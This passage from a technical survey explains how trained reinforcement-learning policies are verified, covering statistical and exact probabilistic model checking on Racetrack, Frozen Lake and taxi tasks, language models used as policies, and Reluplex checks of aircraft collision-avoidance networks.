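3. It draws at random whether the acceleration takes effect, and moves the car.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the car reaches the goal, crashes or has made 10,000 moves.
5. It records whether the run satisfied $\neg crashed\ U\ goal$, the reach-avoid property, and starts again from the same cell.

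The network selects every action, so these runs are samples from the induced Markov chain. The fraction of runs that satisfy the property estimates the probability of reaching the goal safely from that cell. If the network selects an action that the model does not allow, the run moves to a "stalled" state and never reaches the goal.

The simulator stores only the current state, so it can handle models that are too large to write down. It also needs only the network's outputs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the simulator still needs an executable formal model of the environment.

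### How many runs are enough

Each run either satisfies the formula or violates it, so a set of runs is like repeated tosses of a coin with unknown bias $p$. Hoeffding's bound limits how far the observed fraction $\hat p$ is likely to stray from $p$ after $n$ independent runs:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to the tolerated failure chance $\delta$ gives

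$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the Racetrack study's setting, an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 runs, regardless of the number of states or weights. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this only to 26,492 runs, but halving the error quadruples the number of runs.

Hoeffding's bound is loose, especially for probabilities near 0 and 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution and needs only about 9,700 runs for the same error, even in its worst case of $p = 0.5$. A policy with failure probability $q$ completes $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. This drops below 0.05 once $q$ exceeds about $3/n$, so 10,000 runs without a failure put the failure probability below about 0.0003 at 95% confidence. (The two-sided interval splits the 5% between its two ends and gives 0.00037.) Hoeffding's bound on the same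 data allows an error of 0.014, almost fifty times as much. Scenario and conformal bounds on learned safe sets are also based on the number of sampled violations.

The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. The Barto-big map has 30 by 33 cells, including walls, so a few dozen estimates in a complete map may be off by more than 0.01. To have 95% confidence in the whole map, an analyst can divide $\delta$ by the number of cells. With 990 cells, Hoeffding's bound then gives 52,933 runs per cell.

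### Good on average, unsafe from the start line

Gros and colleagues took the network with the highest return on each of three maps and coloured each cell of the track by the estimated probability that a car starting there at rest would crash. On Barto-small, crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1, though higher in the left turn before the goal. On Barto-big and a circular track called Ring, crash probabilities exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the map. The risk generally grew with distance from the goal line, so the average over all cells included many easy starts near the goal.

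More training did not reliably help. On Barto-big, the training curve rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes, and the highest return came at 90,000. An engineer choosing by the curve alone would have kept the 90,000-episode network. Its overall probability of reaching the goal was also higher, but in an area near the start of the track that probability had fallen below 0.25. Since a real race begins there, the later network could well be the worse choice.

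On Ring, the maps revealed a problem with where training runs started. Gros and colleagues trained one network only from the start line and another from random cells. The start-line network took about 17,000 episodes to reach the goal, by the bottom route. From then on it hardly explored anything else, and its training left out the top part of the track completely. The two learning curves could not have shown which network was better, because random starts are closer to the goal on average, so the runs are shorter and the discounted returns higher.

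A low goal probability may also be due to the road. To separate the road's effect from the network's, Gros and colleagues removed the network from the model and computed the best achievable goal probability with an exact model checker. They did this for a stress test on Barto-big in which accelerations failed half the time, compared with 20% in training. Even the optimal policy could not always reach the goal in this test. The network matched the optimal policy only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere.

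The method scaled well. On the finest version of Barto-big, the model had almost 150 million states, yet the number of runs per cell barely grew, and the time per cell grew linearly with map size because the runs became longer. Covering every cell still took a lot of computation, and the whole scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing time. Half-trained networks were the hardest to check. Outcomes vary little for untrained networks, which nearly always crash, and for well-trained ones, which nearly always reach the goal, so a rule that adapts to the variance can stop sampling early. Such a rule can weaken the guarantee, depending on its stopping criterion.

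The maps cover only runs that begin at rest. A car that enters a cell at speed is in a different state from one that starts there, and its crash probability may be far higher.

### Training harder where the policy is weak

In 2021 members of the group, with new collaborators, used such maps to direct training. They interrupted deep Q-learning at regular intervals for evaluation stages, in which they used the statistical model checker to estimate the current network's performance from every cell to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's bound, 738 runs per cell are enough to estimate a probability this accurately.

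Let $E_i$ be the score of cell $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One version of the method changes where new training episodes begin, choosing cell $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1-E_i}{\sum_j (1-E_j)}.$$

If there were only two cells, with goal probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, seven of every eight new episodes would start in the weaker one. The other version doesn't change how starting cells are chosen. Deep Q-learning stores past moves and trains on random samples of them. This version draws more of those samples from episodes that began in weak cells.

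The researchers compared both versions with standard deep Q-learning after the same number of training episodes. On Maze and River, two maps with narrow passages and dead ends, the variance of the return across cells fell by up to about half. Evaluation stages that scored cells by goal probability also raised the average goal probability on these maps. The gain was largest in the dead ends, where the car must first drive away from the goal. Goal probability did not improve on the simpler Barto-big map. Final checks, with an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, supported these results.

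The comparison leaves out the simulation that the evaluation stages need in addition to the training episodes. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2024) developed the approach further in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, where they attribute the brittleness of standard training to the difficulty of discovering strategies that are both safe and successful. Whichever version an engineer uses, the final network needs a separate check, because any update after the last evaluation stage changes the policy measured there.

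### Why the training curve gives a different number

In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues directly measured the gap between training curves and separate checks. PyDSMC is a Python tool that runs statistical model checking on any environment with the Gymnasium interface, the standard way to connect learning programs to simulators, so it needs no formal model. They trained networks on Racetrack and on a grid task, and after every training step they also ran the current network without exploration. The training curve mostly lay outside the 95% interval from these runs. The network saved at the peak of the training curve was substantially worse than the best one saved during the same training. They found only rare cases where the two curves agreed, and had to look for them.

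Several things separate the two numbers:

- *Exploration noise.* During training the program sometimes takes random actions to discover better ones. If it does so 5% of the time, 79% of 30-move episodes contain at least one random action. The deployed policy takes none, so the training figure is often too low. It can also be too high, since a random move may free a car that would otherwise stand still forever.
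- *Changing weights.* The Racetrack curves average the last 500 returns, during which policy churn continues.
- *Truncated episodes.* A run that ends at a time limit cannot record a crash that would have happened later.
- *Averaging over starts.* An average success rate of 90% is compatible with certain failure from one start in ten.

Selecting the best checkpoint (a network saved during training) biases its estimated success probability upward. Suppose 100 checkpoints all succeed with probability 0.90, and an engineer tests each with 100 runs. The best will typically score about 97 out of 100, purely by luck. The union bound corrects for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of checkpoints, which raises the requirement from 18,445 to 41,471 runs per checkpoint. All 100 estimates, including the winner's, are then within 0.01 of the truth with 95% confidence. The checkpoints may share the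 same random seeds, because the union bound does not require independent results. A more efficient solution is to pick a winner with any number of runs and then check it alone with 18,445 fresh ones.

The remaining cause is that reward differs from satisfaction. In one PyDSMC experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with three moving obstacles. It earned up to 1 for reaching the goal, with less for slower runs, and −1 for a collision. Its average return was 0.25. Separate checks found that it reached the goal in 49% of runs and had an estimated collision probability of zero, and Gros and colleagues concluded that it often stood still until time ran out. A policy that reached the goal quickly in 66% of runs, for a reward of 0.9, and collided in the other 34% would have the same average return. The average return alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a policy that often waits from one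 that often collides.

### Stopping rules that break the guarantee

A confidence interval is computed from random samples, so some intervals will miss the true value. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. Many existing tools are unsound because they use intervals based on the normal distribution, which reach the claimed rate only on average over all possible probabilities.

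The textbook normal interval is least reliable when the true probability is near 0 or 1, where safety claims usually lie. If a policy fails once in 100 runs on average and is tested 50 times, there is a 0.61 probability that no run fails. The sample then has no variation, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true value of 0.01. An interval with a nominal confidence of 90% therefore contains the true value only about 39% of the time.

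If an analyst checks the interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough, the experiment is more likely to stop when the results so far happen to be extreme, because the width depends on those results. Budde and colleagues point out that this makes even the Clopper-Pearson interval unsound, although it is sound for a fixed number of runs. They recommend calculating the number of runs in advance for the worst case. Alternatively, an analyst can allocate part of $\delta$ to a rough first estimate and use it to calculate how many further runs are needed. They have built their recommended methods into *modes*, the program that ran the Racetrack checks.

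PyDSMC offers sound methods, but by default it uses the standard ones, which need fewer runs. In the grid experiment, it counted the collision estimate as settled after 1,000 runs, and the reported interval is [0.0, 0.0]. If the true collision probability were 1 in 2,000, there would be a 61% chance of completing the first 1,000 runs without a collision, and the normal interval would then exclude the true value. The Clopper-Pearson interval after 1,000 runs without a collision extends to 0.0037. An estimate of zero would still be within the experiment's stated tolerance of 0.025, but a reader could easily mistake the zero-width interval for evidence of no risk.

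Returns are harder to bound than probabilities because a probability lies between 0 and 1, whereas a sum of rewards may have no known limit. In that case, a very rare run with an enormous reward or penalty could dominate the true average yet never appear in the sample. Budde and colleagues note that no statistical method can then give a sound interval unless the model supplies extra information. This adds a statistical reason to check a formula instead of the return used in training.

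### Rare failures and long horizons

An error of 0.01 is of little use for a failure that should happen once in 10,000 runs. At 95% confidence, estimating a probability of 0.0001 to within a tenth of its value takes about 3.8 million runs, and showing only that a failure probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. The main weakness of plain sampling is that safer policies need more runs to demonstrate their safety.

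The horizon changes the numbers even more. Suppose a robot has a failure chance of 0.00001 at every step, independently of the past:

| Steps | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.005% |
| Unbounded | 0 |

A training programme that ends every episode after 1,000 steps would record a 99% success rate for a robot that is certain to fail eventually. Suppose a better robot completes 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps without failing. If every step carries the same risk, these ten million steps put the risk below about 0.0000003 per step. The chance of a failure over a million steps could still be as high as 26%. This estimate assumes that the risk stays constant after step 1,000, which would not be true if the robot's battery were draining.

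Sampling can sometimes answer a question about unbounded time. In Racetrack, the reach-avoid property is decided once the car crashes or reaches the goal. A car still moving when the simulator reaches its limit is harder to classify. Budde and colleagues assume that every run that will never reach the goal ends in a single state it cannot leave, which a simulator can recognise. This holds for most standard verification models, but not when a network has learned to drive in circles. Recognising such a loop requires storing visited states and knowing something about the transition probabilities, and part of the allowed error has to cover loops that are misidentified. Checking "keep returning to the charger" requires this kind of argument for every run.

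### Robots that nobody can model exactly

For complex robots, sampling is often the only feasible method. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) used statistical model checking to check the safety of a two-legged robot, a car climbing a hill and a magnetic levitation system. The PyDSMC experiments include four simulated robots with continuous joint movements. For one of them, a running robot called Half Cheetah, Gros and colleagues estimated the probability of a negative return over an episode as 0.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.3%, again using the normal approximation.

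Manganaris and colleagues describe a move toward general-purpose robot policies built on foundation models, very large networks trained on broad data. A larger network takes longer to choose each action, but checking it to the same confidence takes no more runs. Those runs are hard to obtain on a physical robot, where 18,445 one-minute trials would take nearly 13 days without a break. With 50 trials, Hoeffding's bound allows an error of 0.19, and even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure probability of 5.8% at 95% confidence.

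The trials must also be independent draws from the situations that the claim covers. If engineers choose convenient starting positions, repair the robot between attempts or stop testing after a good streak, the formulas no longer apply. A simulator makes thousands of independent runs practical, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator, as with any assumed model.

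## Grid worlds and taxis: exact model checking of a trained policy

Statistical model checking samples from transition probabilities that are already specified. If a policy can reach only a few thousand or a few million states, a program can list them all and calculate with those probabilities instead. The result needs no confidence level, and a one-in-a-million failure takes no more work to find than a common one. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that does this for neural networks. (Dennis Gross is not the Gros of the Racetrack studies.) The tool connects policies trained in OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, to Storm, a probabilistic model checker that accepts models in PRISM's language.

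### Listing the states that the policy can reach

COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain one state at a time:

1. It puts the initial state on a list.
2. It takes a state from the list, feeds it to the network and reads off the action with the highest output.
3. It looks up that action in the written model and records the possible next states with their probabilities.
4. It adds any next state that it has not seen before to the list.
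5. When the list is empty, it passes the finished chain to Storm, together with a PCTL formula.

The program follows only the actions that the policy would take. On the slippery grid, the quickest-route policy never reaches the charger, so the program would never evaluate the network there. The program can also stop wherever the formula is already decided, for example at a goal.

Suppose the network's action at the start takes a robot to the goal with probability 0.8 and into a hole with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The chain has three states. Let $x_s$ be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from state $s$. Then $x_{goal} = 1$, $x_{hole} = 0$, and

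$$x_{start} = 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0 + 0.1 \cdot x_{start},$$

so $x_{start} = 0.8/0.9$, about 0.889. A larger chain gives one such linear equation per state:

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\, x_{s'}.$$

Before solving the equations, the model checker searches the chain for states from which no path leads to the goal and sets their values to 0. Without this step, a square where the robot stands still forever would contribute the equation $x = x$, which every number solves. The search also sets the value to 0 for the Racetrack car that drives in circles.

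Model checkers usually solve large systems by repeated substitution. In the example, starting from 0 gives 0.8, then 0.88, then 0.888. A careless rule for when to stop can make the result badly wrong. If the robot had a chance of only 0.0000001 per step of reaching the goal and the same chance of falling, the true answer would be 0.5. A program that stopped once an update changed the value by less than 0.000001 would stop after the first update and report almost 0. Slower methods avoid this by bounding the answer from both sides or by calculating with fractions. "Exact" in this literature means free of sampling error, but results can still contain numerical error. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a later study with the same tool, allows 0.0001 for Storm's numerical error.

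### A better policy than its training record

Frozen Lake is a standard Gym task in which an agent has to reach a frisbee on a grid of 16 tiles, four of which are holes in the ice. A move goes in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Gross and colleagues used deep Q-learning to train a network on this task for 100,000 episodes. The only reward was 1 for reaching the frisbee, and the best average reward over 100 consecutive episodes was 0.56.

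Storm computed a probability of 0.18 that the trained policy falls into the water. All other runs reach the frisbee, so the policy succeeds about 82% of the time. That is practically optimal, since Gross later computed that the best possible policy on this lake succeeds with probability 0.822. Exploration probably explains much of the gap, because at least one action in ten was random throughout training.

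The check also showed where the agent is at risk. The agent always safely reaches tile 9, two rows below the start. If it then slips sideways to tile 10, its chance of reaching the frisbee drops to 0.76. It can fall into only one of the four holes, and only from tile 6.

### From 14 states to three million

Gross and colleagues measured these sizes and times on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The taxi has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Crazy Climber and James Bond are simplified Atari games. In the collision task, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles.

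| Environment | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Time to build chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 152 | 14 | 34 | 0.25 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 5 s |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 499,712 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 3 min |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 33 min |
| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 52 min |
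| Collision, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 65 min |
| Collision, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 110 min |

The method works best on the taxi example, where the policy visits only 3% of the states. Checking with Storm confirmed that the taxi completes both jobs with probability 1 and never runs out of fuel.

In the collision task, applying the policy does not reduce the number of states. Three bodies on 100 squares have $100^3$ possible arrangements, and the chain contains all of them because the policy does not control the obstacles. The policy does cut the number of transitions to about a quarter, since the chain keeps only one of four actions in each state. That reduction let Storm check the chain for the 10 × 10 grid in under four minutes, whereas it ran out of memory on the full MDP. On the 12 × 12 grid, Storm built the chain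 but failed to check it. The number of arrangements grows with the sixth power of the grid's width, so doubling the memory would allow a grid only one or two squares wider.

The check did work on the 10 × 10 grid, where it gave an expected time to collision of 471 steps. Because this expected time is finite, a collision is certain eventually, so the policy satisfies "never collide" with probability 0 over an unbounded horizon.

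### Why a bigger network costs so little

The construction uses the network only in its second step, once for each reachable state. Exact step-wise solvers have to handle a continuum of possible inputs, whereas COOL-MC runs the network on each input in a finite list. A larger network makes each run slower but adds no states or equations. Most of the 2022 policies had four layers of 512 neurons, a size that would be difficult for many exact solvers.

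This reduction in size depends on having a complete written model. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network to divide a repair budget among three bridges, with a reward for each year without a failure, reduced by the money spent. The full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The policy's chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and took 51 seconds to build and check. Under this policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55%. Checking the full MDP showed that the best policy never lets a bridge fail, so the whole 3.55% is due to training. However, Gross stresses that many of the deterioration rates are invented, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for real bridges.

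This problem is subtler when the model is estimated from data. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a treatment policy on a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records, with patients' conditions grouped into 716 clusters. The policy's survival probability is 0.8751, the highest possible in this model. This four-decimal figure doesn't account for error in estimating the transition probabilities or for detail lost in clustering. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and the benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

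The method also needs discrete states and actions. With a continuous position or speed, the list of new states would never end. The analyst then has to group states into regions and accept bounds instead of exact values, as later work on cart-pole does.

Two details affect which policy COOL-MC checks. If the network selects an action that the model does not allow, the tool substitutes the first allowed action in alphabetical order. The guarantee then covers the network with this substitution rule, and a deployed system without the rule could behave differently. The network also receives the exact state by default, which real sensors may not provide. For a taxi whose fuel gauge cannot distinguish 8, 9 and 10 units, Gross and colleagues let the policy take any action that the network would choose at one of those levels. Storm then computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all the possible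 choices.

### Policies that choose at random

Some learning algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train a network that outputs a probability for each action. The 2022 version of COOL-MC always took the network's most probable action. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) keep every action with a probability above zero and weight its outcomes by that probability. If the network assigns probability 0.3 to going up, and going up leads to square B with probability 0.2, this adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.

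They compared this method with two baselines. One was the old most-probable-action estimate. The other ignored the network and checked the full MDP, which gives the most extreme probability any policy could produce.

| Question | Most probable action | Actions drawn at random | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken cross the road? | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) | 1.0 (496 states) |
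| Crazy Climber: is there ever a collision? | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |
| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps? | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) | 1.0 (15,625 states) |

In Crazy Climber, the same network is either perfectly safe or certain to collide, depending on how the program picks its actions, so an engineer has to check the version that will run. The results probably differ because such networks give every action at least a tiny probability, which adds up over an unlimited horizon. Since a real game ends, a formula with a time limit would have been more informative.

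Randomness also removes much of the method's advantage. In all three tasks, the chain for a random policy has as many states as the full MDP, because a policy that can take any action can reach every state the MDP can reach. The Avoidance task took 1.5 seconds when the policy always took its most probable action and 1,325 seconds when it chose randomly.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. This helps in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where several states produce the same observation and the agent has to infer from its history which one it is in. But the next action then depends on both the environment's state and the hidden state. Since the hidden state is continuous, nearly every step produces a new combination of the two, and the number of states to check may be infinite.

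Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replace the hidden state with a limited number of memory nodes. They insert a bottleneck of $B$ units into the network, each limited to the values −1, 0 and 1, so at most $3^B$ different memories can pass through it. They then run the network and record how the memory changes after each action and observation in a table, which gives a finite-state controller. Combining this controller with the POMDP produces an ordinary finite Markov chain.

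One example of why memory matters has three states that look identical to the agent, which must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory node can only choose between up and down at random. With two nodes, it can alternate between up and down, which satisfies the requirement.

If the model checker finds that the controller violates its specification, it returns a counterexample, the critical part of the chain that leads to the violation. Carr and colleagues then either allow more memory nodes or generate new training data from the counterexample and retrain the network. They decide by measuring how close to random the controller's choices are at the critical states. The paper is inconsistent about this rule. In the introduction, nearly random choices lead to retraining, but in the outline they lead to more memory. They report that the procedure scales up to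 three orders of magnitude better than established POMDP solvers, with results within 2% of the optimal benchmark values.

The proof covers the extracted controller, which only approximates the recurrent network, so the controller should be deployed instead of the network. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents the same loop of extraction, checking and refinement as a way to avoid verifying the recurrent network directly, which it describes as hard in general.

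### Language models as policies

COOL-MC needs only an action for each state, and a language model can supply one. For *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) wrote one program that turns a state into a prompt and another that extracts an action from the reply. In the taxi task, the prompt gives the car's coordinates, its remaining fuel and the location of the gas station, and the model should reply with the name of an action. Each prompt omits the history of earlier steps, so the policy is memoryless. They checked five open models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared them with networks trained by deep Q-learning.

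| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n, E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's agent never reaches the frisbee on the frozen lake, although its 0 looks like the best result in the column. Its chain has only four states, and the shortest route crosses seven tiles. DeepSeek-R1's 0 in the taxi task also needs careful interpretation, because the model gave two unusable answers in the six states it reached, and the program replaced them with a default action. The verified policy consists of the prompt, model, extraction program and default action together.

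A language model normally chooses its words at random. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, so their results hold only for that seed. To account for the randomness, they would have needed the model's probabilities, which the software running the models did not provide. Query time also becomes significant when a model writes out its reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours on the 17 states of the frozen lake, about 15 minutes per state.

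These were small models even in 2025, so their poor scores don't indicate what current ones could do. Larger models have since done well in a different role. In his weight-space study, Gross gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the written model of an environment and had them write out all the weights of a small network, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Storm then checked the network. In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first network reached the best possible probability.

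The same experiments show how little the quality of single decisions reveals about the closed loop. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, warn that a language model that names the best action in tested states may still fail as a policy. The weight-space study has an extreme case. A taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

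$$P_{\ge 1}\big[\neg(passenger \wedge fuel < 4)\ U\ jobs\_done = 2\big].$$

One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but satisfied this requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights to correct the wrong choices. This raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but reduced the probability of satisfying the requirement to 0. A single bad action can cause such a drop if every run passes through the state where it occurs. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability returned to 1.

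Gross also took six networks that complete two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The original check could not have revealed this difference because it covered each run only up to the end of the second job.

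## Aircraft collision avoidance: from checking a network to checking encounters

COOL-MC can run a network on every reachable state because the list of states is finite. The distance, direction and speed of an approaching aircraft are continuous, so even a question about one decision covers infinitely many inputs. Much of the early work on such questions used networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and researchers still test new tools on these networks. The first proofs covered single decisions. Later work also modeled the two aircraft and a pilot, and the same networks could then pass or fail depending on how hard the pilot maneuvered.

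### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS X is a family of systems intended to replace the collision-warning equipment on airliners. Its designers model an encounter as an MDP and solve it to produce a table that scores every possible advisory in every situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) puts the raw table at hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer has about 512 MB of memory. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, has a much smaller table, but it still exceeds 2 GB. Engineers therefore trained networks to reproduce the scores, and a prototype with 45 networks takes up less than 3 MB.

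*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used these 45 networks as its test case. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

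The six hidden layers contain 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes $\max(0,z)$ from a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs. A ReLU is active if $z$ is positive and inactive if it is negative. An earlier certification effort had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but sampling cannot exclude an error at an untested input.

### Bounds, relaxation and splitting

The cheapest way to cover a continuous range of inputs is to push intervals through the network, layer by layer. Consider a tiny network with two identical hidden units and the output

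$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x).$$

The output is always 0 because the two units always have the same value, but interval arithmetic does not account for this. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, each unit lies in $[0,1]$. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest possible value of one unit from the smallest possible value of the other, and vice versa, which gives the sound but loose bound $[-1,1]$.

Splitting the input range in half halves the error, since $[0,\tfrac12]$ and $[\tfrac12,1]$ both give the output bound $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$. With $n$ equal pieces, the bound is $[-1/n,1/n]$. A hundred pieces are enough to prove that the output never exceeds 0.01, though no finite number is enough to prove that it is exactly 0. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and cutting each input's range into a hundred pieces would produce ten billion boxes.

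Linear relaxation loses less because it bounds each unit by linear functions of the input instead of by constants. On $[0,1]$ both units are active and equal to $x$, so the output is $x - x = 0$, with no error at all. The difficulty is confined to units whose input can have either sign. If $z$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the relaxation encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines:

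$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

For the tiny network on $[-1,1]$, the upper line is $(x+1)/2$. Choosing $\alpha = \tfrac12$ bounds the output by $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$, which is half as wide as the bound from intervals. A single split at $x=0$ removes the remaining error, because both units are 0 on the left and both equal $x$ on the right.

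Branch and bound computes bounds, stops wherever they settle the question, splits the undecided pieces, and repeats the process on each. Modern verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which Marzari and colleagues include in their survey, can split either the input range or a unit's activation pattern.

Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network is linear, and a linear-programming solver can give an exact answer. However, 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues built the solver Reluplex to postpone these choices. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex gives the input and output of each ReLU separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five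 times.

Reluplex also tightens the bounds on all variables as it runs. Often, after it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds fixed all the others as active or inactive. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries, while the best of five existing solvers solved three.

No such technique can be fast on every network unless a famous open problem has a surprising answer. Katz and colleagues show this by turning any 3-SAT formula into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can check a clause:

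$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

Each clause's value is 1 if any of its three conditions holds and 0 otherwise, and the output layer adds up these values. Extra units force the continuous inputs close to 0 or 1. Deciding whether the sum can reach the number of clauses is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, a standard NP-complete problem. Checking a claimed counterexample is easy by contrast, because it takes only one run of the network.

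Reluplex is exact in theory but uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### What Reluplex proved about single decisions

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, each consisting of a range of inputs and a condition on the scores.

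| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 45 | holds on 41, no answer on 4 |
| Same | "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 36 | holds on 1, fails on 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead, approaching | "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | holds on all |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | same | 42 | holds on all |
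| Four specific encounters | one specific advisory | 1 each | holds on all |
| Large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| Same, after a weak left turn | weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | fails |

The results for the first property alone took almost 110 hours of computation. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between network and table, which simulations had also shown. Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining. They judged the 35 failures in the second row acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory.

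None of these properties specifies where the aircraft go next. The one about an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for one aircraft and 960 for the other, so they pass each other within 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proof shows that the network outputs a turn command in this situation, but no available turn can keep the aircraft 500 feet apart horizontally.

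A sequence of advisories can also fail to prevent a collision even when each one is timely. Suppose two aircraft are flying level toward each other at the same altitude. One of them can avoid the other by climbing or descending, so a step-wise check would accept either advisory. If the pilot accelerates to a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute and holds it, the aircraft gains 100 feet in less than six seconds. But if the advisories are climb, descend, descend and climb, one second each, and the pilot responds with the same vertical acceleration each time, the aircraft is back at its original altitude after four seconds, and the cycle can repeat until the two collide.

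The designers anticipated such reversals. According to *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), the reward behind VerticalCAS, an open-source system for vertical advisories, penalises reversing an advisory. The previous advisory also determines which network makes the next decision, so it acts as a small memory, like the automaton's mode on the slippery grid. Only analysis of the closed loop can determine whether this is enough. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advisories avoids collisions.

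### VerticalCAS: one advisory every second

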